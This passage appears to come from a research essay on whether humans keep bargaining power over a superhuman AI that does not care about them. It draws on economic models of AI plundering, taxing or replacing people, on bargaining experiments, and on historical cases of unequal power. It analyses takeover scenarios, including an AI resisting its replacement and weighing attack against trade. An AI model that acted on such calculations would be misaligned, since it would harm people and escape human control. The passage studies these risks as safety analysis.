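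Wages could still be higher than they are now. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who leave the AI economy and go back to producing as they did before. The AI economy would lose what they had been adding to it. If that economy is efficient, this loss must be at least as large as what the group would produce on its own, so on average their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as their old ones. The argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the group would need both and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, because people own the land as well as their labour.

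This reply depends on the AI respecting property. If the AI needs the valley for power stations and accepts that the inhabitants own it, they can charge a high rent and become rich. If it doesn't accept their ownership, its need for the land gives it a reason to evict them.

Good wages also wouldn't give people much power over the AI. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with such AI "we would not be missed".

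### Turning one conflict into many trades

Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to give an AI a reason to trade instead of attacking. AI systems now belong to the companies that make them. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has reason to resist. Legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

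They also argue against relying on a right not to be shut down, which resembles the right to continuity that Sekatskaya proposes. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring such a right as AI became more capable. The right would also create no new value, since the AI would gain only what people gave up.

Trade creates new value. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. An ordinary court could enforce a contract of this size, whereas nobody could enforce a treaty between humanity and AI. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. The law could then also deter AIs with fines, because they would have property to lose.

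Repeated trade can give an AI a reason to keep the peace. Suppose an AI could gain a net 40 by attacking, but would then have nobody to trade with. Trade brings it 3 a year, and it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Peace is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.95) = 60, so the AI does better by not attacking. But if people's work became less useful and trade brought in only 1 a year, peace would be worth 20 and the AI would do better by attacking, even with the same rights in place.

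Salib and Goldstein argue that people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage. But they set aside the most capable AIs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* quotes a line from their article that these AIs "may simply not need anything from humans".

### How much an uncaring AI would leave

Aydin Mohseni, who wrote *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, built a model of what happens as an AI approaches that point. People and the AI divide a stock of resources that counts as 1. The AI cares only about its own output. How much it is willing to leave people depends on two quantities:

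- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. If θ is 0.3, it would lose 70% of its output if they stopped cooperating.
- The cost of conflict, γ, is the output that people could make the AI lose if bargaining failed, again as a fraction of its full output.

Mohseni compares the result with people's standard of living before AI, when they had all the resources to themselves. AI makes resources more productive when people use them, so people can now live equally well on a smaller share, x. If resources become ten times as productive, x is one tenth.

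If the AI leaves people this share and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x. If there is no agreement, it keeps everything but produces only θ − γ. It therefore prefers the agreement only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which is the same as

x < 1 − θ + γ.

This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. If the AI produced a thousand times as much from the same resources, both options would be a thousand times better and its choice between them would not change. The table shows what the AI would leave when people need a share of 0.1.

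| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most the AI would leave | Enough for the old standard of living? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Yes |

A fully independent AI leaves people enough only if they could destroy more than a tenth of its output. Mohseni does not count this case as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people and leaves them a share only to avoid a conflict.

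As in the bargaining range, these are the most that people could get. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep the human workforce and its infrastructure going, or to match what they would have without an agreement. In one of Mohseni's scenarios, the AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. Resources are three times as productive in human hands, so people need only a third of them to keep their old standard of living. The AI could leave them that much without losing by the deal until it was two-thirds independent. But people fall below their old standard when it is only about one-third independent, because by then it has enough bargaining power to give them less than they need.

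People also weaken their position by competing with each other, like the three countries that could each help one AI beat another. If either of two identical towns can supply copper worth 10 to the AI, and each would have 2 without a deal, they undercut each other until the price falls to 2. Competition between AIs raises what people get, but never above 1 − θ, the value of their cooperation.

A group does better if it controls a chokepoint, meaning something the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else. In an example Mohseni computes, 5% of the population controls the AI's computing and supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they keep their old standard of living until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95%, who have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, fall below their old standard much earlier unless the AI cares about them a great deal. So even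 if humanity as a whole has leverage over AI, most people could have almost none.

### Whether growth makes people cheap to keep

An optimist could object that AI will make the economy so large that people can live well on a tiny part of it, which in Mohseni's model means that x will become very small. But the damage people can do may shrink relative to what the AI produces, as in the bargaining model.

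Suppose the AI is fully independent and its full output is 100 units. People need a tenth of the resources and can destroy 20 units of output, or a fifth, so the AI would leave them enough. If its output grows to 1,000 units, the 20 units they can destroy are only a fiftieth of it, less than the tenth they need. Growth helps people only if their own productivity keeps up. If resources become a hundred times as productive when people use them, people need only a hundredth of them, and being able to destroy a fiftieth is enough again.

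Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Even if people need little, that doesn't give an AI a reason to leave it to them. If they can neither help nor harm the AI, it loses a little output on everything it leaves them and gets nothing back.

How much people can do with a given amount of resources matters much more if the AI cares about them at least a little. One case in the model is a fully independent AI with a capability of 100, all the bargaining power and nothing to lose from conflict. If resources are ten times as productive in human hands, this AI must give people's welfare a weight of about 0.96 out of 1 to keep them at their old standard of living. If resources are a hundred times as productive, a weight of 0.73 is enough. These numbers depend on how the model measures welfare and output, so they don't show that slight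 care would be too little in practice. Mohseni's claim that alignment must become nearly perfect also depends on the AI always wanting more. If the AI eventually had as much as it wanted, less care would be enough.

Mohseni's standard for mutualism is also fairly high. People could fall below it by being slightly poorer than they were before AI, so they might survive for a long time on terms that Mohseni would count as a failure.

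### A ruler who taxes instead of plundering

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about an AI that doesn't care about people. In his example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

Thompson first considers people who can still punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity. The threat works only if punishing the AI would leave them better off than letting it keep the zinc. Otherwise the AI will not believe the threat and will steal.

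He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so the local AI does better by taking little enough that they stay. This assumes that a rival would take less. Moving would not help if the AIs colluded, or if the only zinc lay under the valley.

If people can't leave, the AI's patience may protect them. An AI that takes everything this year leaves people with little reason or ability to produce zinc next year. If it takes only part of what they make, it can collect again every year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it could collect each year as a tax. Let δ be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson shows that it will tax instead of plundering if

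δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the AI could either take 100 tonnes this year and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 a year in tax. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 / 0.1 = 400 tonnes and plundering 100 + 90 = 190, so the AI taxes. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 tonnes and plundering 110, so it plunders.

Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be very patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can make backups. But even an AI that will live for ever would be impatient if it could use zinc to build factories that doubled its resources every year, because a tonne of zinc next year would be worth only half a tonne now. Its δ would be 0.5, and in this example it would plunder. An AI that is expanding rapidly might therefore be a worse ruler than one that has finished growing.

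A patient AI might even limit its own power. Human rulers have sometimes done this to encourage their subjects to invest, and an AI that fixed its tax rate might get more zinc in the long run. Thompson extends the argument to slavery and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these make the slaves more productive. By the same reasoning, an owner would have no motive to look after people who can't work.

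In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of collecting taxes next year does not restrain it. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this argument from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. The AI will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If the zinc is worth 50 and looking elsewhere is worth 40, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

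Refusing to work gives unarmed people power, but less as the AI's alternatives improve. If looking elsewhere becomes worth 55 to the AI, it will not pay in advance, however patient it is. Thompson assumes that the AI then leaves people alone to live at subsistence. The people in the valley could not count on this, because the AI wants the land they live on.

### Whether human output stays worth having

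Mohseni and Thompson both assume an AI that cares only about its own ends, and their mathematics is compatible, but they disagree about whether people's output will stay worth having. Thompson's argument for taxation requires that the AI get more each year by taxing people (T) than it would get after plundering them (s). He expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at mining zinc, he suggests, it could leave the mining to people and use its computing power to solve engineering problems for interstellar travel.

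That is a good reason to think people's work will be worth something. But the AI must also value their output more than what it could do with the resources they use. Mohseni makes this point against Smith, arguing that people can keep their old standard of living through trade only if the value of their cooperation, 1 − θ, exceeds the share they need.

Robots that can mine the same ground would change Thompson's result. Suppose that after driving people out, the AI could get 60 tonnes a year from the mine with robots, instead of 10. Taxing people still brings in only 40. Plundering is now better in the first year and every year after, so even a patient AI would do better by plundering. If the robots could work just as well at another mine, the AI might use them there and go on taxing the people at this one. Whether the AI gains from leaving people in place therefore depends largely on whether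 people and machines need the same land and energy.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would have more reason to find a way to do so if the harm were greater. But greater harm doesn't give them anything that such an AI would accept.

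People can even be worse off if the AI is more patient. Suppose the robots cost the AI the equivalent of 100 tonnes of zinc, which it can pay for by seizing everything in the first year. From the second year on, it gets 60 tonnes a year. With δ at 0.9, this is worth 540 tonnes, compared with 400 from taxing people forever. With these numbers, replacing people beats taxing them whenever δ is above two-thirds. Taxing beats plunder above the same threshold, so any AI patient enough to prefer taxing people to plundering them would prefer replacing them with robots to either.

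## Experiments that vary how much power the weaker person has

The only goal of the AIs in Mohseni's and Thompson's models is output, so they treat people well exactly to the extent that doing so increases it. Humans follow their own interests less consistently. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have given volunteers small sums to share with a stranger, varied what the stranger can do about a bad offer, and recorded how much the volunteers give.

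### Full power to refuse, and none

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum such as $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. The responder has a great deal of leverage because a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the responder has no leverage and gets whatever the proposer chooses to give.

Players who cared only about money would treat the two games almost alike. A responder would rather have $1 than nothing, so a proposer who knew this would offer $1, and a dictator would offer nothing. In experiments, people offer far more. In 2004, Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled the results of many ultimatum experiments and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel pooled the results of 129 papers and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About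 36% of them kept everything, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away.

The gap between the average ultimatum offer (40%) and the average dictator gift (28%) suggests that fear of rejection accounts for less than a third of a typical ultimatum offer. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments. A Hobbesian reasoner who expected no consequences would give nothing, as 36% of the dictators did.

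Dictators' reasons for giving are less clear. Dana and colleagues (2006) warn that giving doesn't prove that the giver cares about the other person's welfare. They let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the other person got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third took the $9. They could have played and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given away $1, so neither pure selfishness nor kindness explains their choice. They seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing somebody. An AI might lack both that motive and kindness.

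In the valley, the AI can take what people already have as well as decline to give them anything. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and confirmed most of it. But they found that dictators gave clearly less when they could also take money from the other person, whereas Engel had found no significant difference.

People seem reluctant to take what looks like someone else's property. Leliveld (2009), in *Ethics in economic decision-making*, had 77 people at Leiden University play ultimatum games over 100 chips, each worth 8 cents to the proposer and 4 cents to the responder. Some proposers saw a picture of the chips on their own side of a table, and they gave away 49 on average. Others saw the chips on the responder's side and left an average of 64 there, close to the 67 that would have given both players equal money. Responders could reject the offer, though, so some proposers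 may have left more because they feared that an apparent owner would be harder to satisfy.

These results are compatible, because someone may respect an owner's claim and still feel less obliged to be generous once keeping everything is no longer the meanest option.

The stakes in such games are small, which usually makes laboratory results a poor guide to serious decisions. This matters less here, because a superhuman agent would also give up very little by sparing people. But the dictators were human and had human feelings about strangers, which a Hobbesian reasoner by definition lacks.

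### Games in which rejection does less damage

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, connected the two games with a number δ between 0 and 1. If the responder rejects the offer, each player gets δ times the share the proposer suggested for them. This is the ultimatum game when δ is 0, but when δ is 1 rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator.

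Fellner and Güth (2003), in *What limits escalation*, varied threat power, which they define as the ability to impose a great loss on someone else while losing relatively little oneself. They measure it by the ratio of the two losses. In their game, if the responder rejects an offer, the proposer gets a fraction λ of their own proposed share and the responder gets a fraction 1 − λ of theirs. The table shows the effect of rejection when a proposer offers 30 out of 100 and wants to keep 70.

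| Rule | Proposer loses | Responder loses | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Suleiman, δ = 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Suleiman, δ = 0.9 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Fellner and Güth, λ = 0.1 | 63 | 3 | 21 |
| Fellner and Güth, λ = 0.9 | 7 | 27 | 0.26 |

Raising δ reduces the damage to both players without changing the ratio between their losses, while raising λ changes that ratio. At a λ of 0.1, the responder can do great damage to the other player at little loss, but at 0.9 the responder must give up nearly everything to do a little damage.

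In every row the responder loses something by rejecting, so a selfish responder would always accept and a selfish proposer would always offer next to nothing. But Suleiman found that offers, responses and beliefs all changed systematically with δ, and Fellner and Güth found that proposers became greedier as λ rose. Responders took some account of their threat power, but they punished greed heavily even when this was expensive.

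Anger therefore gives people more leverage than self-interest would. Thompson's AI ignores any threat that people would be worse off for carrying out, which would be a mistake against responders like these. But *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of such experiments, reports that responders who think their position is weak accept more unfair offers. Responders are least likely to reject unfair offers in the impunity game, where a responder who rejects loses their own share but the proposer keeps the rest, so it seems that most people won't give up money to protest when it hurts nobody else.

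Unequal power can also make agreement harder. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which players could keep rejecting each other's offers while the delay cost them money. Players kept rejecting offers more when one was stronger than the other, and taking the other side's perspective did not help.

In all these games the experimenter sets the balance of power, so a proposer who dislikes a low λ can't raise it. The AI in the valley, by contrast, can shift the balance in its favor by hardening its power lines.

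### A little power can be worse than none

If proposers shared only out of fear, offers would fall as the responder's power shrank and would be lowest when it reached zero. Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008) tested this with a modified ultimatum game in *Less power or powerless*. Offers did fall as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer, but they rose again when the responder was completely powerless, so a powerless responder could get more than one who could do a little damage.

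The researchers attribute the increase to a change in how proposers saw the situation, because facing a completely helpless person made them feel socially responsible. An earlier experiment by Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt is consistent with this explanation. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, dictators in that experiment felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly.

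Some of the fairness in ultimatum games is strategic. Leliveld reviews experiments in which the chips were worth more to the proposer than to the responder. Proposers offered fewer chips when they thought the responder didn't know this. They wanted an offer that the responder would accept, and it only had to look fair. Even then, a significant number of proposers made up for the difference in value.

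Responders in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiments did not foresee that having no power would help them. They preferred more power to less and expected to do better with it, especially when the alternative was to have none. The researchers call this an empathy gap. The responders' preference may still have been sensible, because relying on a proposer's conscience is risky. A powerless responder gets nothing from the 36% of proposers who keep everything, while even a weak threat might have secured something from them.

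Unless a superhuman AI had something like the feelings behind Hume's laws of humanity, people would be very unwise to take these results as a reason to give up their last means of resistance in the hope that the AI would then feel responsible for them. Without those feelings, the AI would offer people less and less as their power fell, and nothing once they had none.

People who have just gained power over someone seem less inclined to be gentle. *Power gained, power lost* (Sivanathan and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments, some of which moved the same people between the two games. Those who went from ultimatum proposer to dictator raised their demands markedly, while those who went the other way hardly lowered theirs. This is consistent with Handgraaf's result, since an ultimatum responder has a full veto, which is much more than a little power. But it is discouraging for people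 facing AI, because an AI that became too powerful to resist would probably have spent some years having to take account of them first.

Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, asked whether power changes how much people care about others in general. Students at ETH Zurich played anonymously over the internet and divided work instead of money. Each pair had 300 simple additions to share, or 600 if the responder rejected the proposed split. The proposer was weak in one version of the game, the responder was weak in another, and the two were balanced in the third. Pairs completed 98 games in all.

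Even the "weak" responder could do the proposer some harm. If the proposer took 30 additions and left 270, a responder who rejected the offer would have to do 330 and the proposer 270. Rejecting would therefore give the proposer 240 extra additions and the responder 60. Proposers still made the most selfish offers more often to weak responders than when they themselves were the weaker side.

Afterwards the players could give part of their fee of 17 Swiss francs to the Red Cross. About 32% did, and how much power they had held made no significant difference. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that concern for others may not vary with power, even though bargaining does. But their measure could easily miss the effect that Handgraaf and colleagues found, because people who feel responsible for the person at their mercy have no particular reason to be more generous to the Red Cross.

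### When the weak can join forces

In the games so far, one weak person faces one strong person. Hobbes thought that the weak could also protect themselves by joining forces. *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (Gordon and Puurtinen, 2025) tested something close to this with 256 students in Finland. Each group of one proposer and three responders stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the proposer divided 100 points and had to give every responder at least 10.

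From the third round on, each responder could put up to 10 points into a common pot. A larger pot gave the responders a better chance, up to 95%, of taking away the proposer's points for that round. Contributors lost their points whether or not the attempt succeeded, and the confiscated points went to nobody. Each responder therefore had an incentive to let the others contribute.

The researchers varied how much the responders had to contribute to have a good chance of success. In one condition, the responders could not resist at all.

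| Resistance | Points offered to the three responders | Successful attempts, share of rounds | Average earnings per responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | None | 16.6 |
| Hard | 52 | 2% | 14.8 |
| Medium | 63 | 16% | 18.6 |
| Easy | 66 | 38% | 19.9 |

An equal division would have given the responders a combined 75 points. Proposers came closest to it when resistance was easy. They offered more as soon as they heard about the pot, before anyone had used it, and losing their points in one round did not noticeably change their offers in the next. Hobbes would have expected this, since in his account fear of what others could do is enough to change how people act.

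Proposers whose responders were helpless were no more generous than those whose responders could resist only with difficulty, so the increase in generosity that Handgraaf and colleagues found at zero power did not appear here. This may be partly because the rules reserved 30 points for the responders. Proposers in the "impossible" condition gave up only 21 of the 70 points they controlled, or 30%, which is close to the average in dictator games. The number of responders may also matter. Gordon and Puurtinen cite recent evidence that people behave more selfishly when they have power over a larger group. If an AI were like people in this respect, it might behave more selfishly with power over eight billion people than with power over a few.

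Responders earned slightly less when resistance was hard than when it was impossible, because they spent points on attempts that almost always failed. They tried to resist about equally often in the three conditions that allowed it, between a quarter and a third of the time. When resistance was hard, they gradually became willing to put up with worse offers.

### Fighting and stealing in the laboratory

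Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, had people fight over resources to test the paradox of power, the prediction that a poorer side will fight harder and gain on a richer one. They ran 24 experiments with 279 people. In *The Paradox of Power* (2008), they report that poorer players often improved their relative position. The richer side did so only when fighting was decisive enough.

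This is good evidence that the model describes people who differ in wealth. But the players were all human, so it doesn't show how someone would fare against an opponent whose effort was a hundred times as effective as their own.

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) let people specialise, trade and steal from each other at no cost, with no outside authority to stop them. Some groups came to respect property anyway. Their members organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then did not steal. Giving people ways to protect their own goods made things worse on average. The researchers conclude that Hume was right to call property a convention. But that convention arose among people who all stood to gain from trade, and it's hard to see what argument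 humans could use to persuade an AI that gains nothing from trading with them.

Wilson's *Competition or Collusion* describes an experiment with two unequal classes, elites and peasants. When the elites had greater access to the peasants, violence among the elites rose sharply. When their access was limited, they took considerably more tribute. The experiment gives some support to Thompson's hope that rival AIs would limit each other's demands, but the people who benefited might have to live amid a war between the AIs.

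## Historical and biological cases of unequal power

The volunteers in these experiments risked a few dollars each, and their power over one another ended with the session. In the century after American independence, when land and lives were at stake, the United States went from fearing the Native American nations on its borders to having little to fear from them.

### From treaties to battles

In the 1790s the federal government had little money and hardly any army, and Native nations could ally with Britain or Spain. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was too serious to risk for a few intruders, whose settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times their value in taxes. He preferred to send troops against the intruders, which he thought fairer and cheaper.

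Seventy years later the troops were fighting for the settlers. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the change as a choice between fighting for land and getting it by treaty, based on what each would cost. According to a newspaper summary of their figures, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's short introduction to the paper, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, puts the turning point at about 1830.

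Part of the explanation is that fighting became cheaper for the settlers. At first they did the fighting themselves or relied on local militias, but a standing army shifted most of the expense to taxpayers elsewhere. Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers can gain from a war in which the population as a whole loses. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal policy, quotes this point with approval. Bargaining also became harder. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the eastern tribes mostly farmed land that other tribes recognised as theirs, whereas the Plains tribes followed the bison and had more trouble enforcing a claim to any particular place.

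The army's losses were low. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes through the end of the nineteenth century, in which the army acknowledged just over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. That is about three per engagement.

The number of treaties is a poor measure of how well the weaker side was doing, though. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) describes using software to compare the wording of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and place them on a scale from mild to harsh. The terms grew harsher from the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles. The standing army came too late to explain this. *Reason* dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and *The American Conservative* to the years after the Civil War. The settlers' growing numbers and the loss of British support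 for Native nations after the War of 1812 probably explain more.

Spirling also checked whether the President's loss of the right to negotiate treaties in 1871 mattered, and found little sign that it did. He concludes that specific institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker party when the other side's power is overwhelming. If the same is true of AI, legal schemes like Salib and Goldstein's would have to achieve their purpose before the gap in power grew that large.

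The threat of force could also lower the price of a peaceful sale. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a theory of bargaining under threat on these treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. According to the Independent Institute, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million in 1851, and the government then failed to pay as agreed. The price was about six cents an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $1.25.

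Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, argue that settlers could combine raiding and trading. In their model, the settlers first decide how much violence to use, which can include settling in ways that drive off game and spread disease. The Native people then decide how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer for the land, and a refusal means war. Settlers use more violence when violence is easy or resistance is hard, because it lets them offer less. If sympathisers make resistance easier, the settlers use less violence and pay more for the land.

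This fits the bargaining model of war quite well, since a side that grows stronger can usually get better terms without fighting. Battles probably became more common in large part because the settlers who wanted war didn't have to pay for it. A single AI would bear its own losses, so it might well take the valley by treaty, on terms that left the inhabitants very little.

The outcome also depended on how much the stronger side wanted the land. In Michigan, where demand for land was lower than in Georgia, most Native communities refused to move west, and only 651 people out of roughly 8,000 went. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on their territory. In 1835 American officials got a small group of Cherokee to sign a removal treaty. The Cherokee government called it invalid, but the army marched the people who remained to what is now Oklahoma. Similarly,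 nobody could sign a treaty for all eight billion people, but an AI that wanted one could look for someone willing to sign it.

### Keeping nothing worth stealing

Some weak groups have found ways to make robbing them unprofitable. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to describe villages in west central Africa that sold ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to travelling caravans in the later nineteenth century. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 members, though some had thousands. The caravans controlled the supply of guns, most villages had no defences, and robbers could flee to the coast before anyone caught them. One traveller remarked that the attacker always won in the region's wars.

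A village that built up a large stock of ivory therefore invited a raid. If it collected only enough for its own needs, neither robbers nor traders had a reason to come. The villages solved this problem by trading on credit. The caravan paid in advance with goods like cloth, tobacco and alcohol, most of which the villagers used up before anyone could take them back. The villagers hunted elephants or gathered rubber only after receiving payment, and they often took months or years to deliver what they owed. The caravan could not steal ivory that the villagers had not yet collected, just as the AI in Thompson's model could not steal unmined zinc.

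The debt also gave the caravan a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

Selling on credit worked badly when the caravans wanted slaves or livestock, because both were already there to be seized, unlike goods the villagers had yet to produce. When one chief failed to pay his debt, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. Travellers rarely mention this kind of credit in the first half of the century but often do in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola and caravans had turned to ivory and rubber. That timing is good evidence for Leeson's account, although merchants also give credit for many ordinary reasons.

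Villages with much of their wealth in slaves or livestock charged each caravan a fee before they would trade. The fee spread the losses from robbery among the caravans that paid, though it could not stop robbers, who refused to pay. In an invented example, if one caravan in ten robs a village of goods worth 90, a fee of 10 from each of the other nine covers the loss.

The valley's land resembles the slaves and goats more than the ivory, since it is already there for the taking.

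### Slaves who outnumbered their owners

Slave owners lived on the work of people who often far outnumbered them. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had nearly half a million slaves and about 30,000 white inhabitants, and it grew much of the sugar and coffee that Europe consumed. That August the slaves rebelled and began burning plantations. French officials abolished slavery in the colony two years later, partly because they needed the rebels as allies against Britain and Spain.

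When Napoleon sent an army to retake Saint-Domingue in 1802, the value of the colony's labour did not protect the labourers from French violence. The army's commander, Charles Leclerc, wrote that he would have to kill all the black adults in the mountains. Planters were used to replacing workers who died with new captives from Africa, so these particular labourers had little bargaining power.

Yellow fever killed Leclerc and most of his army. War with Britain then cut off reinforcements, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation, and Haiti agreed to pay.

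The Haitian Revolution is famous partly because nearly every other large slave revolt in the Americas failed. The Haitians also fought soldiers who had the fragile human body on which Hobbes based his case for equality. Yellow fever killed many of those soldiers, but an AI would not be vulnerable to it.

### Allies of the conqueror

A strong newcomer can recruit some of the weak to fight the others, so the weak may not join forces against the strong as Hobbes expected. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence, attributes Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztec Empire partly to his alliances with discontented subject peoples. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the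 Aztecs for decades. Francisco Pizarro had a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor, but a civil war had divided the empire and disease had weakened it.

The Tlaxcalans made a reasonable choice in joining the side that could beat their worst enemy, and Spain rewarded them with privileges that most other peoples didn't get, including a degree of self-government. They could hardly have known how many more Spaniards would follow, or that Spain would need them less once the Aztecs had fallen.

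The Chinese general Wu Sangui made a similar bargain in 1644. He let the Manchus through a pass in the Great Wall in return for help against rebels who had taken Beijing, and the Manchus kept the city. They gave Wu a large territory in the southwest to govern. In 1673 they moved to take it back, and he started a revolt, which failed.

These cases support Tyrrell's objection to Hobbes that a strong man can also find allies. An AI that wanted the valley could offer the people of the next valley a share of it, and they might be sensible to accept if they expected the AI to win anyway.

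### Partners that stopped being useful

Partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes. A partner can punish cheating only if it has something to withhold. Soybean plants, for example, reduce the oxygen supply to root nodules whose bacteria stop providing nitrogen.

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has none. The biologist Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported this in 2016 and worked out how it probably lost them. The gut has little oxygen, so the organism gets its energy without mitochondria. Its ancestors still needed them to assemble the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins contain,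 until they acquired bacterial genes that do the same job elsewhere in the cell. The mitochondria then disappeared. The partnership had continued after the host stopped needing mitochondria for energy, but it ended once the host had a substitute for the last function it needed from them.

American farmers replaced their horses and mules in much the same way. The country had about 26 million around 1915, and roughly a quarter of its cropland grew their feed. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, only about three million remained. A horse could still pull as much as before, but a tractor didn't need feeding when idle, and farmers could use the land that had grown feed for other crops. Much of the decline happened because farmers stopped breeding replacements. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat, mainly because people enjoy riding.

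Some very unequal partnerships do last. Nearly all complex organisms still have mitochondria, but most of the mitochondria's genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left. In domestication, too, one species gains great influence over the other's reproduction and care. Chickens outnumber people by more than two to one, a great reproductive success, but most live short lives in crowded sheds. If people survived on similar terms, an AI would decide how many people there were and how they lived.

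### Invasive species and the balance of power

Bengio and colleagues draw on biology and history to argue that negotiation depends on a balance of power. Two nuclear-armed countries can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that peace is no longer stable if one finds a reliable way to destroy its rival. Bengio and colleagues say that strong imbalances between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side.

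They admit that many species cooperate, and that even a predator needs its prey to survive. But they think invasive species may be a better comparison, because predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas developers are designing AI to do what humans do. When an invader has large advantages, the native species usually ends up in a diminished role, if it survives at all.

A hungry predator will eat the last prey it can find, even if that leaves it no food for next year. Prey often survive because predators starve when prey become scarce. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam by accident in the 1940s or 1950s, could live on lizards when birds ran short, and it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. An AI that had its own factories would be like the snake, since it could destroy people without losing what it needs to keep running.

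The comparison with invasive species partly assumes its conclusion, because people usually call an introduced species invasive only if it spreads and does harm. Most introduced species don't cause extinctions. Developers also have at least some influence over an AI's goals, whereas nobody chose the snake's appetite. Bengio and colleagues would agree that design matters, since they conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design.

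### How far the analogies carry

Everyone who uses these cases already knows how they ended, and so can choose the ones that suit an argument. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gathers examples in which power did harm, so it can't show how often the strong left the weak alone. Leeson looked for a case in which weak people found a way to trade safely. Spirling's evidence is less selective because he collected the treaties of a whole period, but they all come from one country.

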